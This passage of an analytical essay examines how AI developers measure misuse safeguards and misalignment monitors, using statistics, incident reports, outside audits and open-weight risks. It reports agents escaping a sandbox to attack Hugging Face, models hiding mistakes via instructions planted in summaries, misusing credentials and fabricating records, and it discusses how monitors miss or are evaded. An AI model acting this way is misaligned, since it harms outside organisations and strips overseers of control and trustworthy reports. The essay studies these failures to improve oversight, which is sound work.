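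In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level, so a different set-up might have prevented much of the harm.

But a faulty test doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. In one case, they did so after a different agent told them to. Others saw the same message board and refused to join. Earlier models tended to stop when a sandbox blocked them. Customers will also give agents impossible tasks and poor instructions, so a model that behaves well only in a carefully prepared test isn't safe to use.

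Anthropic's cases may be different. If a misconfigured hacking exercise leaves real organisations within reach, a model could attack one believing it was part of the exercise. Judging whether this happened would require examining the model's reasoning as well as the configuration.

The earlier breaches, the wiki posts and the notices to more than 100 organisations suggest that agents exceeded their limits fairly often, even if OpenAI is right that a rare combination of events caused the Hugging Face attack, which it calls an outlier. METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

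METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst breaches, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. An investigator could then give the same model only solvable tasks, or give an older model the impossible tasks, and measure how much each change reduces breaches.

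## How is monitoring for misalignment judged?

Experiments like these could explain why an agent broke its limits, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many similar cases its monitor has missed. That number is harder to estimate for misalignment than for misuse.

Monitoring for misalignment is hard to judge partly because there are few confirmed cases. Developers can test a misuse classifier by paying red-teamers to attack it hundreds of thousands of times, roughly as real attackers would. To test monitoring for misalignment, they can instruct a model to misbehave, but that model may leave different traces from one that oversteps without instruction. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

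A monitor for misalignment also has less to compare behaviour against. A customer has an account history and may have verified their line of work, whereas an agent has only its task, which is often vague. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages and turned off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. Two careful reviewers might disagree over whether this was misalignment or an honest misreading, and the monitor's measured accuracy depends on whose label is used.

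### Thirty cases without a miss

The most direct evidence is a monitor's score on examples with known answers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with red-teaming and audits of current traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic, but there are few of them.

A monitor with a true miss rate of *p* would catch all 30 of 30 known cases with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰. For a miss rate of 10%, that probability is about 4%, so a perfect result is just enough to rule out 10% at the usual 95% confidence. A miss rate of 5% can't be ruled out, because it would give a perfect result about 21% of the time. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three: after *n* cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

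| Cases caught without a miss | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but real ones often aren't. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A monitor that catches one will probably catch most of the others, so they are closer to one case than to 27. If 30 cases came from only five incidents, and the monitor caught or missed each incident as a whole, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 45%.

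The recorded Hugging Face attack is also only one case, regardless of how many agents took part. When OpenAI replayed it, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI had already used the incident to improve the monitor.

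The September incident, in which a model reached the internet, is a fairer test because it was new and the monitor was running live. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. This is a good result, but one success in one attempt is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%.

To get more examples, OpenAI uses auditor agents, which keep changing a task and its surroundings until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records without telling the user. The developer can then check whether its safeguards would detect each failure. But because the auditors choose situations that cause failures, their results don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary work.

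### Looking for what the monitor missed

Collections of known cases leave out failures that nobody has noticed. A developer can look for these by checking a random sample of the activity its monitor passed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's first layer consists of probes, and that a language model also reviews a random 5% of what the probes let through. Frontier training runs and internal coding work go straight to the language model.

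Suppose the probes catch 90 real problems and pass a million other pieces of work, and the reviewer checks 50,000 of those and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the passed work could still contain about three problems per 50,000, or 60 in the million. The probes would then have caught only 90 of 150 problems, a recall of 60%. Recall could be even lower if the reviewer makes mistakes, because problems that both the probes and the reviewer miss wouldn't be counted.

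Comparisons between models have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and the monitor's recall, so halving either would halve the flags. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so better behaviour probably explains much of the difference. But recall may have changed too, since it depends partly on how much the model's reasoning reveals.

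### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but that monitoring is only an additional layer behind alignment. This argument is more convincing for released models than for models in training. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain of the model's alignment then. Monitoring also supplies some of the evidence that a model is aligned, so a less readable chain of thought weakens that evidence.

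*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, describes two kinds of tests OpenAI uses to measure monitorability. Non-adversarial tests don't interfere with the signals the model gives the monitor, so they show what its reasoning normally reveals. Adversarial tests give the model an incentive to evade the monitor, so they show what it can hide. A poor adversarial result doesn't mean that the model hides anything in everyday work, and a good non-adversarial result is little evidence of how well monitoring would work on a model that has something to conceal.

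The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two stand-ins for monitorability, which were how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better, and models with certain architectures, reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

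They rightly call both measures imperfect. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them all out, so these results concern what a model could leave out more than what it actually omits.

Developers have some control over how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored, because this depends partly on architecture. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

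### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's reasoning, so they miss any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. If that reasoning becomes less revealing, a falling figure could mean that models recognise fewer tests or only that they mention it less.

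A more recent OpenAI study found that models that often reason about how they will be judged (OpenAI calls this metagaming) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This differs from the worry that a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is grading it. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap between tests and real use depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about finishing the task no matter what.

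Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests can help a developer choose between two models even if the measured failure rates are wrong. For example, if one model ignores 8% of warnings in a test and 4% in real use, and another ignores 4% in the test and 2% in real use, the test ranks them correctly but doubles both rates. OpenAI doesn't report rates for its study, so the actual size of the gap between test and real-use rates is unclear.

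Tests can also reveal enough to stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But a test finds only the failures its designers thought of. The model OpenAI built to work alone for long periods failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

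More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For agents, another language model imitates the tools' responses. This preserves the variety of real work, but an inconsistent tool response can still reveal the simulation, and more capable models are better at spotting such inconsistencies.

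### Tests with the classifiers switched off

The UK's AISI ran some of its 2026 tests with the developer's classifiers switched off. Such tests show what the model tends to do when nothing blocks it, but not how well the classifiers work.

A model that is more hazardous without safeguards can be less risky to use with them. In a hypothetical example, one model takes a dangerous action in 20% of unprotected runs, and its safeguards stop 95% of those actions, so 1% of runs end badly. A second model does so in only 5% of unprotected runs, but its safeguards stop just 60% of those actions, so 2% of runs end badly.

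Measuring the hazard is still useful. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from learning what the model would have done next. They can also fail, and developers sometimes turn them off, as OpenAI had done in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. A hazard figure describes those situations quite well, but to estimate the risk from a product, testers have to run the model again with its safeguards on.

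### What incident reports can show

Real incidents occur outside artificial tests, and one is enough to prove that a kind of failure happens. OpenAI published six in September under a new disclosure framework, including one that a test designer might never have thought of. A model had found the right answer to a question about lakes, but the user wanted a source from the web, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet in order to cite it.

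Another report describes versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in training that wrote instructions into their task summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. A monitor that examines only the latest work might find the effects of such an instruction but not its source. OpenAI's investigating agents can now examine transcripts from before and after a summary, which should help them find the source.

Incident reports can't show how often misalignment occurs. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the six cases don't reflect the frequency of misalignment. Any OpenAI employee can propose a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it.

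Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 attempted to work around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure is more informative than a list of incidents because it has a denominator, but it counts only the attempts that Anthropic's monitoring detected. If the monitoring detected half of all attempts, the true rate would be twice the observed one.

### Safety cases for training

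Whoever writes a risk argument has to combine all this evidence and say where it is weak. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make an AI model harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

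The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main guidelines:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and should clean up the training data.
- They should track how often models recognise tests, with a threshold that blocks further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought.
- Sandboxes should withstand attacks by versions of the model from the same training run.
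- Developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.
- Live monitoring should have high recall and be able to pause a run automatically.

The rule about graders protects the monitor. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, training could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. The threshold for recognising tests has a similar weakness, because a model could meet it by no longer mentioning when it recognises a test.

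A safety case for training also can't conveniently measure risk by hours of attacker effort, as misuse cases can. Clymer and colleagues could convert those hours into risk because human attackers eventually give up, whereas agents can keep trying for as long as a run lasts, and there may be thousands of them. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious breach, and the monitor misses 10% of breaches, which is roughly the upper limit on its miss rate after 30 detections without a miss. The developer should expect one undetected breach.

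The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Safety Cases*, an AISI paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that such documents can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, but also lists unsolved questions about how to write and use them.

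### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic's written argument has had at least one outside test. Its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes many of the systems that monitor the company's own agents. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of them, with substantial access to internal information (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and METR concluded that none severely undermined the report's major claims. That supports the argument for Opus 4.6 as it stood in March. The exercise covered only part of the monitoring and took place six months before Mythos 5.1, so it can't confirm the claims in that model's system card.

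*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also found new vulnerabilities. According to CNA, one vulnerability could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but the testers haven't verified this. They examined the system as it was on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

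The public also learned much less than OpenAI did. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the testers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Even in METR and Redwood Research's more open review of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI defined the period under review.

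On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research will have a team of six working inside the company for four months to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The fourth claim supports the third, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors couldn't have detected one.

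METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's monitors may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer exercise in one respect. OpenAI may redact confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

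In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have far less access than Sam Altman promised. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with employee-level access. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired make a similar complaint and say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

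## How mature are these safeguards, and where do they not reach?

There is no agreed rule on how much misuse a classifier must catch, so its auditors lack the kind of standard that accountants have for what counts as revenue. Outside audit is therefore only one sign of a mature safeguard, and it depends on several others.

| Criterion | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measures | FAR.AI's comparison of four models under identical conditions; GovAI's proposal for common benchmarks | A test that all the large developers take, with published results |
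| Independent replication | Attacks by government institutes and non-profits on developers' systems | Outsiders repeating the accuracy tests that developers run on their own detectors |
| Data on real outcomes | Threat reports, studies of banned accounts, disclosed incidents | A sound estimate of how much misuse and misalignment goes unnoticed |
| Technical standards | Guidance from AISI, the Frontier Model Forum and the EU | An agreed minimum recall or maximum response time |
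| Outside audit | Reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms the companies accepted | Regular audits that a developer can't decline or edit |
| Coverage | Models that run on their developers' own servers | Copies of open-weight models that other people run |

Large companies already use detection and intervention every day, but outsiders still have few ways to tell a good system from a poor one.

### What outsiders can't yet check

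In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty about safeguards to a shortage of shared metrics. FAR.AI's comparison has since helped a little, but it measures the resources an attack requires and not how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks, which developers also need to know.

Another obstacle is that outsiders who test a commercial detector may learn only whether it flagged a text, not the probability score it assigned. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that testers can't calculate average precision without those scores. Average precision summarises how a detector performs across all the thresholds its developer could choose.

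A tester who sees only a classifier's flags can't tell whether it misses dangerous requests because its threshold is lenient or because the detector is close to its limit. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold might change those figures to 99% and 2%, which would mean the detector is good but set leniently, or to 91% and 10%, which would mean it is already close to its limit.

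Evidence on outcomes is weaker still. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in a G7 reporting scheme. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world, though organisations that join such a scheme are probably more open than most. Other studies found that even leading companies often had no system for linking incidents to their safety documents.

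OpenAI has since done some of the checking that the OECD found lacking, although this followed an unusually public failure, the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitor and changed its rules on when to pause.

Standards have the same gap between documents and performance. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The frameworks differ in scope and detail, and many don't connect a dangerous capability to its likely real-world effect. Outsiders then have to infer what risk a company considers acceptable from its actions, such as delaying a release. OpenAI's target of an alert within 30 minutes is more concrete than most of what the frameworks contain, but OpenAI set it only for itself.

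### Three assessments in thirteen months

The broadest independent assessments come from a series that governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series, and its writers have full control over the content.

The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which drew on 96 experts, concluded that moderately skilled users could often get around monitoring and intervention. It still considered many of these safeguards simple to adopt and effective in typical use. But nobody had a thorough quantitative understanding of how well they worked in real settings, and it was unclear how often people used jailbreaks to do actual harm.

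The November 2025 update put more weight on combining techniques. Bengio and colleagues judged every current technique flawed, but thought that layering them could give much stronger protection. They also cited research showing that a system with several layers was vulnerable to attacks designed to break each layer in turn. Adding layers therefore helps most against attackers who don't know what the layers are.

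The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. It considers chain-of-thought monitoring effective but sometimes unreliable, and says that methods for detecting deception in a model's internal computations lack robustness and reliability. Users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or dividing it into steps.

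Within a year, experts thus went from describing the typical successful attacker as "moderately skilled" to describing them as "sophisticated". Some of this improvement in safeguards is probably real, because it fits the longer jailbreak times that AISI measured for biological misuse. But the change is in how experts described the evidence, and they had no common scale for measuring it.

The experts are also more independent of AI companies than their evidence is. Independent reviewers can discount a company's claims, but they can't replace data that only the company has. The November update puts an asterisk on any source published by an AI company, and on any preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. The figures on prompt injection and the research on breaking several layers of safeguards both have one.

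The February report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the studies of probes that Anthropic and Google published in January or the agent incidents later in the year. More recent outside tests are narrower, and their results are mixed. FAR.AI found two models expensive to jailbreak, while testers found new vulnerabilities in the internal agent monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Protection against misuse may have matured faster than monitoring for misalignment, perhaps because developers have had more practice defending against attackers.

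### What the industry itself calls young

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, refers to the "nascent state of frontier mitigations". This description covers all five kinds of safeguard, including access controls and detection.

Developers are combining several methods, none of them fully proven. The Forum separately remarks, more narrowly, that research on training a model's behaviour is nascent, and gives this as its reason for adding other safeguards. Read alone, that remark could suggest that the added safeguards are proven.

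The Forum's June 2025 list of unfinished work is consistent with the wider description. It includes standard ways to test safeguards, individually and together, and evidence of how they perform against realistic threats. Developers have made progress since, but neither item is complete.

### Copies that the developer can't watch

Everything so far concerns models that people use through the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model themselves. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't see what they ask it, stop an answer or cut off their access.

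When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can update the classifier for every user at once, and the fix can work quickly. In one experiment that Bengio describes, after a single example of an attack, a system resisted more than 95% of attacks of the same kind. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, which is why Zhuo and colleagues call the controls on such models static.

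Withdrawing a model doesn't work well either. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove it, which is a real obstacle for casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, share it or upload it somewhere else.

Companies that build a service on an open-weight model can add detectors themselves. They can instruct a second open model to act as a classifier. Since they hold the weights, they can also read the model's activations and train probes on them. This takes more work than using a closed model, which usually comes with some filters. François and colleagues report that the available safety tools often duplicate each other or don't work together, which makes them slower and more expensive to deploy.

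Such detectors can protect a company against dishonest customers and its own agents. They don't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of a model, because the attacker has no reason to install them. This is already a problem. According to the November update, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

For open-weight models, most of the protection has to be in the weights before release. Training a model to refuse is the least durable option, since users can retrain it. In recent studies, researchers also reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Filtering the original training data seems to last longer. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective as later defences at preventing harmful retraining, though it may also remove useful abilities.

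OpenAI used some of these techniques for the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reported that even versions retrained for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. Testing this before an irreversible release was sensible, but OpenAI ran the test on its own models, and attackers have more time to find better methods.

Some detection methods could help investigators trace the model behind an attack after it happens. Developers can embed identifying patterns in a model's weights, and researchers can sometimes infer which model another was derived from. Some modifications to the model defeat these methods, and they don't prevent the attack.

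Access controls on a closed model depend on the security of the computers that store its weights. Theft of the weights would be worse than a deliberate open release, because the developer would not have prepared them for use without outside safeguards. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft. Some companies have promised to protect their weights against criminal groups and dishonest staff, while others have made no public commitment.

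### How long a restriction can last

The value of restricting a closed model depends on how soon an open one can do the same things. Bengio and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap had been shrinking, and the research organisation Epoch AI put it at about one year using an index that combines 39 benchmarks.

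In April 2026, Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos Preview to a small group. If open models still trail by about a year, an open model of similar general ability would appear around spring 2027. The lag for a particular skill, such as developing exploits, could differ from the average over many benchmarks.

A one-year lag can be enough for defenders to do a lot of good, but only if they use the time. Suppose they get access immediately and repair half of the remaining flaws every four months. One-eighth of the flaws would remain after a year, compared with just over a third if the lag were only six months. Slow vetting has the same effect as a shorter lag, because a hospital loses a month of repairs for each month it waits for approval.

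Biological risks are less suited to this approach. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer. Delay still helps by giving governments more time to prepare, but a year is unlikely to be enough by itself.

Open models also limit what a perfect safeguard can achieve. In an invented example, an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 3% with the best open-weight model and 5% with an unguarded leading model. If the leading model's developer blocks every attempt, the attacker can switch to the open model, so the chance of success falls only to 3%, which removes half of what the leading model would have added. Once an open model also gives the attacker a 5% chance, restricting the closed model prevents almost nothing, although restricting newer, more capable models may still matter.

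A developer could justify releasing another open model on the grounds that similar ones are already available. Policymakers call the extra danger from a release its marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues think it is reasonable to estimate this, but warn that small increases can compound. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5%, the risk would end up 63% higher, even though every release looked acceptable compared with the one before.

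### The case for openness

François and colleagues argue that openness can make AI safer. Their paper came out of a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. When a model's weights are public, outsiders can examine how it works, test it for flaws and build safeguards for languages or communities that the developer neglected. Users who control the whole system also don't have to worry that an unannounced update will break a working safeguard.

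Several authors who argue for openness work for companies that release or host open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting them. Open weights would let independent researchers repeat experiments with probes, which they can't do on a closed model without its developer's help. Poor replication is one of the main weaknesses of the evidence on detection, so openness would help strengthen that evidence.

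Open-weight models can help during an emergency, as when Hugging Face's investigators used one after the attack by OpenAI's agents. A hospital or law firm that can't send its records to an outside company can run one privately. In poorer regions, an open model may be the only affordable starting point for adapting AI to local needs.

François and colleagues draw an analogy with security software, quoting the US cybersecurity agency CISA on the consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. The analogy is persuasive for many cyber capabilities, because a public tool lets defenders find the same flaws and fix them. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where nobody can distribute a fix. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

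For the most dangerous models, the argument for open tools is stronger than the argument for open weights. A developer could publish a detector, or at least its test methods and error rates, while keeping the model closed. Publishing the detector itself would let attackers practise against it, so it might be better to release it only to qualified researchers. For models that aren't capable enough to be very dangerous, the benefits of open weights may well outweigh the risk.

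### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets safety and transparency duties for general-purpose models. A 2025 code of practice describes how developers can comply. For the most advanced models, it covers evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and reports of serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a model is hosted, the Commission could require changes to its safeguards. If a model is open-weight, the Commission could stop the developer from distributing it further, but could not stop people from using copies they already have.

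California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting. This makes it easier to hold a company to its promises, but does less to ensure that those promises are good, because a company can be transparent about using a weak monitor.

Incident reports, like counts of banned accounts, cover only what a company notices, so a developer with a poor monitor may look safer than one with a good one. For the reports to be useful, a regulator also needs some evidence of what share of incidents the monitor catches and how much activity it covers.

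Audits could supply that evidence. Illinois will require them from 2028, and California's registry could help developers and regulators find auditors. But a detector that misses half of all attacks could pass an audit that only confirms the company followed its written procedures. A more useful audit would include test cases the company hasn't seen, measure how long staff take to respond, and check whether a decision to stop a model stops every running copy.

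The accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary. One study cited in the November update found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Companies may be more willing to keep commitments that customers can check than ones that only an auditor with inside access could.

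Responsibility for open-weight models is harder to assign. The original developer may have tested a model carefully, a second company may have retrained it, and a third may have removed its remaining safeguards before someone used it in an attack. Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled who is accountable for such modified models. Until lawmakers settle this, protection against private copies will depend largely on measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching software and keeping offline backups.
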